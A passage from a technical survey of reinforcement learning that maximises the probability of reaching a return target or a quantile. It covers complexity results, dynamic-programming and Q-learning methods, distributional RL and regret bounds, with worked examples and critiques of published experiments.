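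*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) extended this line of work with an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε. The algorithm handles constraints on expected cost and constraints that must hold with certainty, either at the end or throughout the run. None of these constraints requires success with a given probability, such as 90%.

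### One budget and one probability

NP-hardness is only a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, determined its complexity more precisely. In their version, every step has a non-negative integer cost, and the run ends at a final state, which it reaches with probability 1. They ask whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget B with probability at least α. With costs written as negative rewards, this is P(G ≥ −B) ≥ α.

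These problems are classified by whether the agent has choices and whether a run can return to an earlier state. A Markov chain is an MDP without choices, such as the process that results from following a fixed policy. In an acyclic problem, no state can recur. Any problem with a short, fixed horizon becomes acyclic once each state has a separate copy for each step.

| Problem | Complexity for a single budget |
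|---|---|
| Acyclic Markov chain | PP-complete |
| General Markov chain | PP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Acyclic MDP | PSPACE-complete |
| General MDP | PSPACE-hard, in EXP |

"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

**PP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast random simulation accepts at least half the time exactly when the answer is yes. The acceptance probability can be extremely close to one half, which is why PP-complete problems are hard to solve exactly. Simulation is still often accurate enough to evaluate a fixed policy. About 10,000 runs give its chance of success to within roughly one percentage point, which is enough to tell 90% from 85%, but not 85% from 85.0001%. In a general chain, single runs can also be very long. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and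 Lohrey, 2016) later placed that case in the counting hierarchy, a group of classes built on PP and probably smaller than PSPACE.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may need exponential time. For an acyclic MDP, a solver can follow one sequence of actions and outcomes at a time and reuse the memory for the next, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Simulation is less useful here because it evaluates one policy at a time, and there may be too many to try. A policy can also be too long to write out in practice, because the best action can differ for each total spent so far.

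Haase and Kiefer proved PSPACE-hardness with a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to add the next number on a list to a running total. The first player wants the total to end at exactly T. Replacing the second player with coin tosses turns the game into an MDP, but an agent that only has to stay within a budget B would never add anything. To give it a reason to add numbers, they made each cost k bring a small chance, proportional to k, that the run ends immediately, and made every run that reaches the last stage go over budget. The agent does best by bringing its total cost as close as possible to B without exceeding it, which requires the same planning as the original game.

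**EXP** contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Haase and Kiefer show that the problem for general MDPs is EXP-complete if the condition on the total cost can combine several inequalities, such as requiring a total between 90 and 100. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXP-complete problem, even if P = NP. Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is also EXP-hard for a single budget, and Piribauer and Baier still report only PSPACE-hardness for that case.

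All these results assume that the input gives costs in binary. A budget of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits, but a solver that tracks the total cost may need a table with a million entries for each state. If the input used one stroke per unit of cost, it would be about as long as the table, and the same algorithm would count as polynomial. The notation does not change how long the computation takes. Building the table is usually feasible for a budget of a few thousand units, but a budget of a trillion requires coarser units or another method.

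### No fixed end to the run

Haase and Kiefer can stop counting once the total cost exceeds the budget, because the total never falls. If a run has no time limit and includes both gains and losses, the total can move up and down indefinitely, and no finite table is guaranteed to cover it. Piribauer and Baier show that an algorithm for this case would also solve the Positivity problem, the problem of deciding whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers. After decades of work, nobody knows whether any algorithm can do this for every such sequence.

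Discounting helps because distant rewards matter less and less. For a Markov chain with whole-number rewards, *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) shows how to compute the probability of reaching a target to any chosen precision. This may not settle whether the probability is at least α, since no finite precision is enough if the probability equals α. The paper also gives a polynomial-time test for whether the discounted return takes any single value with positive probability. If no value has positive probability, counting a return exactly equal to the target as a success or a failure makes no difference for that chain.

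### A faster approximation

Exponential utilities avoid the large table, since an agent can maximise them without tracking past rewards. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use them to approximate the target criterion. For any λ < 0,

P(G ≤ τ) ≤ E[exp(λ(G − τ))],

because the exponential is at least 1 whenever G ≤ τ and positive otherwise. For each λ, the policy with the highest exponential utility makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The method finds the best policies for a whole range of λ, calculates how often each one actually falls short, and keeps the best.

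Marthe and colleagues tested this on a shop that orders stock for ten periods under random demand. The method found 20 different policies. The table gives the number of failures per million runs for three targets, each a fraction of the highest expected profit.

| Policy | Target 25% | Target 33% | Target 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Best of the 20 policies | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
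| Exact optimum, tracking the total | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 |

The approximation reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 2 to 9, but the exact optimal policy's failure rate is still 4 to 20 times lower. The gap arises because the approximation ignores past profits, which vary a lot in this problem. In a second test, where rewards were rare, the gap almost disappeared.

The theoretical guarantee applies to the bound on the right-hand side, which can be far above the true probability of failure. If τ is at least as high as the best expected return, the bound is at least 1 for every policy and is therefore uninformative. The approximation thus suits an agent that wants to avoid an unusually bad result, but not one that needs an unusually good one.

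## Probabilities and quantiles as two readings of one problem

The methods described so far fix a target and maximise the probability of reaching it. A quantile criterion instead fixes the probability and finds the best level that can be reached with it. In the two-step example, one table is enough to solve both problems, because it gives each policy's probability of earning at least the amount at the top of each column.

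| Policy | G ≥ −1 | G ≥ 0 | G ≥ 1 | G ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always b | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a after +1, b after −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b after +1, a after −1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best of the four | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row is a curve that falls as the target rises. Let p\*(τ) be its height at target τ. An agent with a target of 0 reads off 0.75. An agent that requires a success probability α looks for the highest target at which the curve is still at least α:

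best level for α = max{τ : p\*(τ) ≥ α}.

For α = 0.9 this level is −1, and for α = 0.6 it is 0. Both readings depend on whether some policy satisfies P(G ≥ τ) ≥ α. The curve separates the pairs (τ, α) for which such a policy exists from those for which none does.

No single policy produces the whole curve. The third policy is best for targets of 0 and 1, but it can end at −3, so two others are more likely to reach −1. The fourth is the least likely to reach 0, but no policy is more likely to reach −1 or 2. The curve therefore includes both a 75% chance of at least 0 and a certainty of at least −1, although no policy achieves both.

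### Which quantile

Quantiles are usually labelled by the probability of falling short, so let β = 1 − α. Roughly, the β-quantile of a return is the level that it falls below with probability β. When the return can take only separate values, several levels may fit that description. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. Every number from 0 to 1 is a median of the payoff. Two conventions pick out the ends of the range:

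- the lower quantile is the smallest λ with P(G ≤ λ) ≥ β;
- the upper quantile is the largest λ with P(G < λ) ≤ β.

The condition P(G < λ) ≤ β is the same as P(G ≥ λ) ≥ α, so the upper quantile is the highest level that a policy reaches with probability at least α. Maximising this quantile gives the reading of the curve described above.

The lower quantile can differ greatly from the upper one. The third policy in the table ends at −3 a quarter of the time and otherwise at 0 or +1. At β = 0.25 its upper quantile is 0, but its lower quantile is −3, because P(G ≤ −3) already equals 0.25. The lower quantile alone gives little hint that the policy reaches at least 0 three times in four. Always choosing a has a lower quantile of −1, so it is preferred under the lower convention but not under the upper one.

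The disagreement disappears if β rises even slightly above 0.25, because both quantiles of the third policy are then 0. At β = 0.25, a target in effect counts towards the upper quantile if the chance of reaching it is at least 75%, and towards the lower quantile only if that chance is more than 75%. Hau and colleagues use the upper quantile, Xia and Pan use the lower one, and both groups call their choice value-at-risk.

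### Raising the target until no policy can beat it

Xia and Pan turn the link between quantiles and probabilities into an algorithm. Let Q(G) be the lower β-quantile of the return. Their lemma implies that for any level λ,

P(G ≤ λ) < β if and only if Q(G) > λ.

A policy's lower β-quantile is above λ exactly when its probability of ending at or below λ is less than β. By definition, this quantile is the first level at which P(G ≤ λ) reaches β, so if the probability has not reached β at λ, the quantile must be higher.

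Suppose λ is the quantile of the agent's current policy. By the lemma, another policy improves on this quantile exactly when it ends at or below λ with probability less than β. Xia and Pan's method has an inner level that finds the best policy for a given target and an outer level that chooses the target.

1. Start with any policy and compute its quantile λ.
2. Find the policy with the smallest P(G ≤ λ), using the remaining target as part of the state.
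3. If this smallest probability is below β, switch to the new policy and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise keep the current policy, because no other has a higher quantile.

In the two-step example with β = 0.3, suppose the agent starts with the policy that always chooses b. This policy returns −3, −1, 0 or +2 with equal probability, so its quantile is −1. The smallest possible P(G ≤ −1) is 0.25, attained by choosing a after a gain and b after a loss. Since 0.25 is below 0.3, the agent switches to this policy, whose quantile is 0. The smallest possible P(G ≤ 0) is 0.5, which is above 0.3, so the search ends with a best quantile of 0. The search always ends, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and every switch raises the quantile.

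The agent should keep the policy it had before the last round, not the one that the last round produces. The policy that always chooses a also attains the smallest P(G ≤ 0), but its quantile is only −1. Xia and Pan point out that someone who knows the best quantile can find a policy that attains it by setting the target at the next lower possible return, which is −1 in the example. Minimising P(G ≤ −1) gives the right policy.

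In their largest speed tests, Xia and Pan used the reward at a single step instead of the return, after the process has run long enough to settle into a steady state. The probability that this reward is at most λ equals the long-run share of steps with a reward of at most λ. Minimising this probability is an ordinary average-cost problem, with a cost of 1 on each of those steps, and the agent has no remaining target to track. They generated problems at random, with rewards between 0 and 100 and β = 0.1, and compared their method with a baseline that solves a separate problem for every possible target.

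| States | Actions | Xia and Pan's method | Every target separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 12 s | 1,573 s |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 s | 83,083 s |
| 1,000 | 100 | 133 s | 171,044 s |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,349 s | about 8.9 million s (estimated) |

The two methods found the same quantile in the three cases where both finished. The largest case had 951,511 possible targets. Xia and Pan solved the problem for 1,000 of them and estimated from the time taken that solving it for all of them would take about 103 days.

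The baseline is weak, though. The smallest probability of ending at or below λ never falls as λ rises, so a planner can use binary search, which would need to solve only twenty problems to cover 951,511 targets. At the roughly nine seconds per problem that the estimate implies, this would take about three minutes, compared with 22 minutes for Xia and Pan's method. The tests show that trying every target is wasteful, but not that Xia and Pan's way of choosing the next target is the fastest.

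Xia and Pan also applied the method to a small power network with wind generation and a battery. The reward is the power sold to the main grid, which is negative when the network buys power. The best quantiles for β = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were −1.6, −0.6 and 0.6 in the model's units. Under the policy for β = 0.1, the network spends less than 10% of the time buying more than 1.6 units. Each quantile was optimised separately, so a single policy for running the battery may not achieve all three.

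### Carrying a probability instead of a target

An agent can also pursue a quantile without fixing a target. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) adds a probability level to the state. This level works like an allowance for falling short. It starts at β, and the agent divides it among the possible outcomes of the next step. The agent can accept a high risk after one outcome if it accepts less after another.

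Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ, gives reward rᵢ and leads to state sᵢ, and the agent assigns it the allowance qᵢ. Without discounting, the best guaranteed level v satisfies

vₜ(s, β) = max minᵢ [ rᵢ + vₜ₊₁(sᵢ, qᵢ) ], subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ β,

where the maximum is over the action and the allowances. The minimum appears because the agent must be able to guarantee the level after every outcome. An outcome with an allowance of 1 drops out of the minimum, since the agent has written it off.

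In state s₁ of the two-step example, an allowance below 0.5 guarantees a further reward of 0, through action a. An allowance of at least 0.5 but below 1 guarantees +1, through action b. If β starts at 0.25, the allowances after a gain and after a loss can average at most 0.25.

| Allowance after +1 | Allowance after −1 | Total guaranteed after +1 | Total guaranteed after −1 | Overall guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
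| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best division gives the whole allowance to the bad outcome. After a gain the agent has no allowance left and chooses a, and after a loss it has an allowance of 0.5 and chooses b. The agent with a remaining target of 0 found the same policy. Li and colleagues describe how, in general, good results lower the level and make the agent more conservative, while bad results raise it and make the agent more aggressive.

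Li and colleagues stated the recursion for the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the condition Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ β belongs to the upper quantile. The lower quantile needs a strict inequality. For a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the agent can use its whole allowance on the outcome 0, so the formula gives 1, although the lower median is 0. Li and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm does give 0, so in this case the error affects only the formula.

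Unlike a remaining target, which can be any number, an allowance always lies between 0 and 1. The problem is still not easy, because the best guaranteed level can jump at as many points as there are possible totals. For whole-number rewards of size at most R, Li and colleagues' running-time bound grows in proportion to R, so the method is pseudo-polynomial, like the one that tracks the total. For other rewards, they suggest storing v at a fixed number of levels, such as 10,000.

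One pass of Li and colleagues' algorithm gives the best level for every β, while Xia and Pan's algorithm finds it for one β at a time. Xia and Pan compared the two on finite-horizon problems, with 50 steps, 10 states and 10 actions in the standard setting. Average running times were similar, but those of Li and colleagues' algorithm varied far more from problem to problem. When the horizon changed, their standard deviation was 59.7, compared with 1.2 for Xia and Pan's algorithm.

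Li and colleagues applied their method to the decision when to start HIV treatment. In their model, a woman can start treatment or wait at each six-monthly visit. Treatment protects her immune system but raises her risk of heart disease, and the return is her remaining quality-adjusted years of life. They computed policies for the levels β = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and treatment generally started earlier at higher levels. For example, a 60-year-old with a certain moderately low immune cell count would wait at a lower, more cautious level but start at a higher one. They also report that the recommendations were unstable close to the points where the best action changes, so the results are more useful as evidence that the level matters than as a guide to treating any one patient.

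### Why one fixed level goes wrong

Maximising the same quantile at every step, instead of dividing the allowance, can give a worse guarantee. With this method, the planner takes the β-quantile of the last reward, adds it to the reward before, takes the β-quantile again, and so on back to the start. In the two-step example, this is the first row of the allowance table. The agent has an allowance of 0.25 after either outcome, always chooses a, and guarantees only −1 when it could have guaranteed 0.

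Over many steps, the calculated level can also be far above or far below the real one. Suppose each of ten steps independently gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the planner uses β = 0.1 at every step.

- If each step pays 1 with probability 0.95, the 0.1-quantile of every step is 1 and the planner calculates a level of 10. The chance of actually earning 10 is only about 60%.
- If each step pays 1 with probability 0.85, the 0.1-quantile of every step is 0 and the planner calculates a level of 0. The agent in fact earns at least 7 about 95% of the time.

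Limiting the risk to 10% at each step is different from limiting it to 10% for the total. Over ten steps, a planner with the per-step limit ignores how the small risks add up, while a planner with the limit on the total treats ten separate bad outcomes as if they would all happen together.

Li and colleagues compared this shortcut with their method on a game in which a player moves along a row of positions with different rewards. Their method was guaranteed to do at least as well at every level, and did, because it finds the best achievable quantile. They conclude that an agent maximising a quantile stays time-consistent only if it updates the level as it acts.

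### From the level back to the target

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, found a way to avoid the search over divisions. Their recursion draws a level u at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, for the next state, and then takes an ordinary quantile:

vₜ(s, β) = maxₐ β-quantile of [ r + γvₜ₊₁(s′, u) ].

Here the next state s′ and the level u are both random, and the quantile is the upper one. The recursion works because putting a uniform random number into a quantile function produces a random value with the corresponding distribution. In s₁, a random level gives 0 half the time and +1 half the time. Adding the first reward gives totals of −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 0.25. The probabilities that this random total is at least −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so a single calculation reproduces the whole curve. This distribution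 combines the best result at each level. No policy has it as its distribution of returns, so the agent still has to follow the policy for the level it wants.

To follow that policy, the agent updates its level after each step. If it was counting on a return of v and receives a reward r, its remaining target is (v − r)/γ, and the new level is the smallest one at which it can still guarantee that target in the next state. In the example, the agent counts on a return of 0. After a first reward of −1, it needs +1 from the last step, and the smallest level that can guarantee this is 0.5. The probability level and the target therefore carry the same information, and the curve for the current state converts one into the other.

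Hau and colleagues' recursion can work from sampled transitions when the probabilities are unknown, and they used it to build a learning algorithm.

### Where the same division fails

Dividing a probability level among outcomes does not work for every measure of risk. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share β of outcomes. In 2015 Chow and colleagues proposed maximising it by dividing β in a similar way, and many later algorithms relied on their method. In 2023 Hau and colleagues used a one-step example to show that the method is not always optimal.

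The process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, a risky action gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action gives 0. In the second state, the only action gives 10. With β = 0.5, the safe action has a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of the outcomes are all 0. With the risky action, the worst half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, which average −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the proposed method calculates 4, however finely it divides the levels.

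For a quantile, the agent chooses both its actions and the division to raise the guaranteed level. Both choices are maximisations, so their order does not matter. CVaR measures the worst outcomes, so its division has to be a minimisation. The proposed method in effect lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the worst outcomes are distributed, but a real policy must be fixed beforehand. Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the accumulated reward avoid this fault.

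### Long-run averages

The curve becomes much simpler if the agent cares about the average reward per step over an endless run. Filar, Krass and Ross (1989), in *Percentile Objective Criteria in Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, posed both readings for this case, seeking the best target at a given probability and the best probability at a given target. They also asked whether any policy achieves a given target with a given probability. Their controller looks for a policy that is "good enough", but none may exist if both numbers are too high.

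Suppose first that from any state, some policy can reach any other state. Random variation then averages out over an infinite run, and some policy attains the best possible long-run average with probability 1. The highest achievable probability of reaching a target is therefore 1 for targets up to that average and 0 for higher ones.

Otherwise, the process may end up in one of several regions that it never leaves, and the only lasting uncertainty is which one. Suppose a firm can choose a safe project that earns 5 per period forever, or a risky one that settles at 8 with probability 0.6 and at 2 with probability 0.4. The highest achievable probability of reaching a target is 1 for targets up to 5, 0.6 for targets above 5 and up to 8, and 0 for higher targets. The highest target the firm can reach with at least 90% probability is therefore 5, which rises to 8 if it requires only 50%.

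Filar and colleagues solve the general case by giving a reward of 1 for every step in a region whose best average meets the target, and 0 elsewhere. The highest expected average of this new reward equals the highest probability of ending in such a region. The agent does not need to track a remaining target, because no finite stretch of gains or losses changes an average over an endless run, so a fixed rule for each state is enough.

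According to Xia and Pan, a 1995 article by Filar, Krass and Ross described the discounted version as an open problem. White's 1993 work on discounted target probabilities had already supplied much of what was needed to solve it, because anyone who knows the best probability for every target can work out the best quantiles.

### Quantile queries in verification

Computer scientists who verify systems arrived at the same exchange of known and unknown through a practical problem. A standard query computes the probability that a task finishes within a fixed time or energy budget. For *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, Ummels and Baier (2013) worked with an operating-systems group that wanted to fix the probability instead and find the smallest sufficient budget, such as the energy a server needs for a more than 98% chance of completing all its tasks.

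The answer depends on who makes the choices. The answer to an existential query is the smallest budget that is enough under some policy, and the answer to a universal query is the smallest that is enough under every policy. The driver who wants a 90% chance of catching her plane needs only the toll road's 46 minutes if she picks the route herself. If someone else picks it, she must allow the motorway's 80 minutes to have the same chance whichever route they choose. Verification often requires the universal version, because engineers want a guarantee that holds however the system schedules its processes.

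The two kinds of query are duals. A budget fails the universal test exactly when some policy keeps the probability of success too low, so the smallest budget that passes is also the limit below which such a policy exists. Ummels and Baier can therefore solve either kind of query by solving its dual.

Queries that require either certainty or just a nonzero chance are easy, because the answer depends only on which outcomes are possible. A driver who wants certainty on the motorway must allow 80 minutes, whether the chance of a jam is 20% or one in a million. Ummels and Baier find the answer in polynomial time by working outwards from the goal in order of increasing cost, much as a route planner finds the shortest path.

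For probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, one can find the smallest sufficient budget by trying larger and larger budgets up to a proven bound. This can take exponential time when the system has choices. For a Markov chain with whole-number costs, the search takes pseudo-polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard even then, because finding the smallest sufficient budget also settles whether any particular budget is enough, which is itself an NP-hard question.

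## Learning target-reaching policies from experience

The recursion on the augmented state uses the probability of every next state and reward. An agent that does not know these probabilities has only its own experience of taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′. It can use many such observations to estimate the probabilities and then plan with the estimates, or it can estimate each action's chance of success directly.

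### Q-learning with a remaining target

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action without a model. To pursue a target, the agent stores a number Q(s, x, a) for each state, remaining target and action. This is its estimate of the chance of success if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step it calculates the new remaining target x′ = x − r and moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards a new value y:

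Q(s, x, a) ← Q(s, x, a) + η [ y − Q(s, x, a) ]

- If the run continues, y is the highest of the estimates Q(s′, x′, a′) over the next actions a′.
- If the run ends, y is 1 when x′ ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise.

The agent's only reward is therefore a 1 at the end of a successful run. In the two-step example, suppose all estimates start at 0 and η is 0.1. The agent loses 1, arrives in s₁ needing 1, tries action b and receives +1, so Q(s₁, 1, b) rises to 0.1. If b gives −2 next time, the estimate falls to 0.09. If the agent keeps trying every action and gradually lowers η, this estimate settles at 0.5, and Q(s₁, −1, a), which applies after a first reward of +1, settles at 1. The estimate at the start moves towards each of these equally often, so it settles at 0.75, the exact answer.

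With discounted returns, the remaining target becomes (x − r)/γ, but y is not multiplied by γ because γ discounts rewards and Q is a probability.

### Rare successes

If all estimates start at 0, none changes until the agent first reaches its target. An agent with a 0.1% chance of success on each run needs 1,000 runs on average to succeed once, and has a 37% chance of no success in the first 1,000. One success is also too little to compare two policies. Distinguishing success rates of 0.2% and 0.1% takes roughly 12,000 runs of each policy.

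An agent that maximises expected return usually learns something from every reward. If it instead maximises the probability of reaching a target, every run that falls short counts as 0, whether it misses by 1 or by 100.

### Training many targets on one run

A run that misses one target may still reach a lower one. Suppose the two-step agent loses 1 and then gains 1 by choosing b.

| Target | Remaining after the first reward | Remaining at the end | Result |
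|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | success |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | success |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | failure |

The agent can update its estimates for all three targets from this one run, because the target doesn't affect how the environment behaves. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) call this "stock editing" in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their "stock" is the reward accumulated so far plus a starting amount that the user chooses. If the starting amount is minus the target, the stock is always minus the remaining target.

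The technique cannot reveal the results of untried actions. An agent with a target of −1 should always choose a in s₁. If it rarely explores, its runs contain little information about b, which it would need for a target of 0.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested stock editing on the video game Pong. They trained a neural network to finish with whatever discounted score the user requests, by minimising the average distance between the actual and requested scores. Over 12 training runs, requests for 2, 1, −2 and −4 produced average scores of 1.90, 0.88, −2.06 and −3.97. A request for 4 produced only 2.26, probably because the training data contained too few high-scoring games. They could not reproduce these results without stock editing.

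To make the task learnable, they also cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount factor of 0.997 per step, a point scored after 25 seconds adds only about 0.32 to the discounted score, so later play has little effect on it. The experiment shows that one network can serve many targets, but it measures average distance, not the probability of reaching a given score.

### Learning to arrive on time

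*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies Q-learning with a remaining target to the problem of driving to a destination within a time budget. The state is the current junction and the time left, the action is the next junction, and arriving in time gives a reward of 1.

The main test used a 5 × 5 grid of junctions. The travel time on each road was random, with a mean between 1 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. After training, the estimated chance of crossing the grid from corner to corner in time stayed below 50% for time budgets up to 20 and was close to 100% for budgets of 23 or more. At the centre of the grid, the learned policy went down when less than about 17 units of time were left, and right when there was more. Farhi interprets this as a switch to a longer but more reliable route. But with 17 units left at the centre, either direction probably makes arriving on time almost certain,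 so small errors in the estimates could also explain the switch.

For larger grids, Farhi replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, which took 44 minutes to train on a 10 × 10 grid and 16.5 hours on a 60 × 60 grid. He does not report how often the driver arrives on time on these grids.

The experiment has no baseline, and Farhi leaves comparisons with other routing methods to future work. It therefore does not show how much more often the driver arrives on time than she would by taking the route with the shortest average time. The difference may be small on this network because travel times vary little. Even if all eight roads on a direct route have the largest standard deviation, the total travel time has a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

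The learned values are not exact probabilities either, because the algorithm multiplies y by 0.99 at every step. An eight-road route that always succeeds gets a value of 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92. This can also make the driver choose a less reliable route. An eight-road route with a 95% chance of success scores 0.877, while a ten-road route with a 96.5% chance scores 0.873. Setting the factor to 1 removes the problem, since every run ends when the driver arrives or her time runs out.

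### Learning the whole return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of the return for each state and action, instead of only its mean. One common method, QR-DQN, trains a neural network to output quantiles of this distribution. If 75 of 100 equally spaced quantiles are at or above x, the estimated chance of a return of at least x is about 75%. Most such agents choose the action with the highest mean, but they could instead choose the action with the highest estimated chance of reaching a target.

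An agent that compares these distributions with the original target at every step makes the same mistake as the driver who gives herself a new 60 minutes at each junction. Tracking the accumulated reward only when choosing an action is not enough either. Ávila Pires and colleagues describe a method that does this, which Lim and Malik proposed in 2022 for a different risk criterion. It tracks the reward when choosing actions but learns only one return distribution for each state and action.

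Suppose the agent in the two-step example can also leave before the first reward and take a lottery that reaches the target with probability 0.6. If its learned distribution for s₁ is based on always choosing a, the action with the higher mean, the agent predicts a 50% chance of success from staying, so it takes the lottery. But it would succeed 75% of the time if it stayed and chose a after a gain and b after a loss. To predict this, it must learn a distribution that depends on the remaining target as well as the state.

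Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore give the stock to the network as an input. They prove that the corresponding planning method finds the best policy for maximising a threshold probability when the horizon is finite. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the guarantee can fail if the return must exceed the target, because the agent may wait forever, like an agent that keeps postponing its only bet.

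Another of their experiments shows how a trained agent behaves once it can no longer achieve its aim. The agent moved through a small grid and was trained to seek exceptionally high returns. Its best possible return, about 4.5, required three wins in a row, each with probability 0.5. After losing the first bet, it could no longer exceed the level it was aiming for, so all its actions scored the same and it chose between them at random. It finished with nothing in about 3% of runs, although it could still have secured at least one sure reward after the first loss. The agent was trained to maximise the expected amount above a level rather than the probability of reaching it, but both criteria give equal value to all outcomes below the level.

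### Exploring to find the best quantile

Hau and colleagues' 2024 algorithm learns policies for a quantile objective without a model. Its estimates are guaranteed to converge eventually, but the guarantee does not limit how much the agent loses while learning.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, prove a limit of this kind for an agent that learns a model. They measure the loss by regret, which adds up, over all runs, the difference between the best achievable quantile and the quantile of the policy the agent used. Their agent repeats four steps:

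1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the runs so far.
2. Form the set of all models that are consistent with the data. This set shrinks as the data grow.
3. Choose the policy and the model in this set that together give the highest quantile.
4. Follow that policy for one run and add the result to the data.

This approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent does well if the chosen model is right, and otherwise gathers data that help correct it.

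For N runs of T steps each, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is with high probability at most of the order of

(2/κ)^(T+1) · T · √(SANT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest jump in the distributions of future reward that can arise under any policy. Regret grows with √N, so the average loss per run approaches zero. But the first factor is enormous for all but the shortest runs. With ten steps and κ = 0.1, it is 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. Regret can never exceed NT anyway, so the bound says nothing until the agent has completed more than 10²⁸ runs. It multiplies the worst possible sensitivity at every step, and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved. They also leave open how to carry out step 3 efficiently.

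### What smoothing repairs

Quantiles are difficult to learn because a small error in an estimated probability can change them greatly. Suppose that a policy returns 0 with probability p and 10 otherwise. Its lower 0.25-quantile is 10 if p is 0.24 and 0 if p is 0.26. An agent with an imperfect estimate of p may not know which quantile is correct.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, replace the β-quantile with the average of the quantiles at levels between β − w and β. With β = 0.25 and w = 0.1, the example becomes:

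| Probability of 0 | Exact quantile | Smoothed quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The smoothed value changes gradually, so a small error in p changes it only slightly. But smoothing also introduces a bias. At p = 0.24, the exact quantile is 10 and the smoothed one is only 1. The algorithm therefore reduces w as it learns, using w = β/log(e + n) in run n, counting from 0.

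The bias disappears once w is no larger than ρ. For each policy, take the difference between β and the probability of returning less than the policy's β-quantile. The smallest such difference over all policies is ρ. The regret is then with high probability at most of the order of

T · e^(β/ρ) + (T²/β) · √(SAN),

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponential dependence on the number of steps has gone, but the bound now depends exponentially on β/ρ. In the example with p = 0.24, ρ is at most 0.01, so w becomes small enough only after about e²⁵, or 70 billion, runs.

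Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm has expected regret of at least order (T/ρ)√(AN) on some problems with only two states. Exact computation also remains hard after smoothing, since deciding whether a fixed policy's smoothed quantile is at most a given number is PP-hard.

### Selling with a quantile in mind

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on a problem like Simon's house sale. A seller has ten periods to accept an offer. The first offer is always 5, and every later one is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. They compared the algorithm with six others, all designed for expected return, and added up each algorithm's shortfall from a reference quantile over 2,000 runs. Returns are scaled so that the highest offer is worth 1.

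| Quantile level | Smoothed quantile method | UCBVI | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 9.13 | 114.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 2.79 | 56.38 |

UCBVI is an optimistic learner of expected returns. The results are averages over three repetitions. None of the competitors was trained for a quantile, so the test does not compare the method with other quantile learners, such as Hau and colleagues' algorithm.

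For level 0.1, the paper reports only regret in expected return, where UCBVI did better (15.73 compared with 229). The learned selling rule suggests that the quantile result would also have been poor. Under the rule shown in the paper, the seller would accept any first-period offer of 14 or more, which implies an estimate that she can secure no more than 14 by waiting. But a seller who refuses everything below 19 until the last period receives at least 19 with probability 1 − (19/25)⁹, or about 92%, so her lower 0.1-quantile is at least 19.

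The simplified planner does not find this rule because it maximises the 0.1-quantile again in every period. As the deadline approaches, it lowers its acceptance price to keep a 90% chance of getting at least that price from then on. The seller only needs a 90% chance as measured from the start, so she can hold out for 19 even when time is short. The reference quantiles also come from a simplified search, so a policy with a small shortfall in the table may not be close to the best possible.

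### Pass/fail rewards for language models

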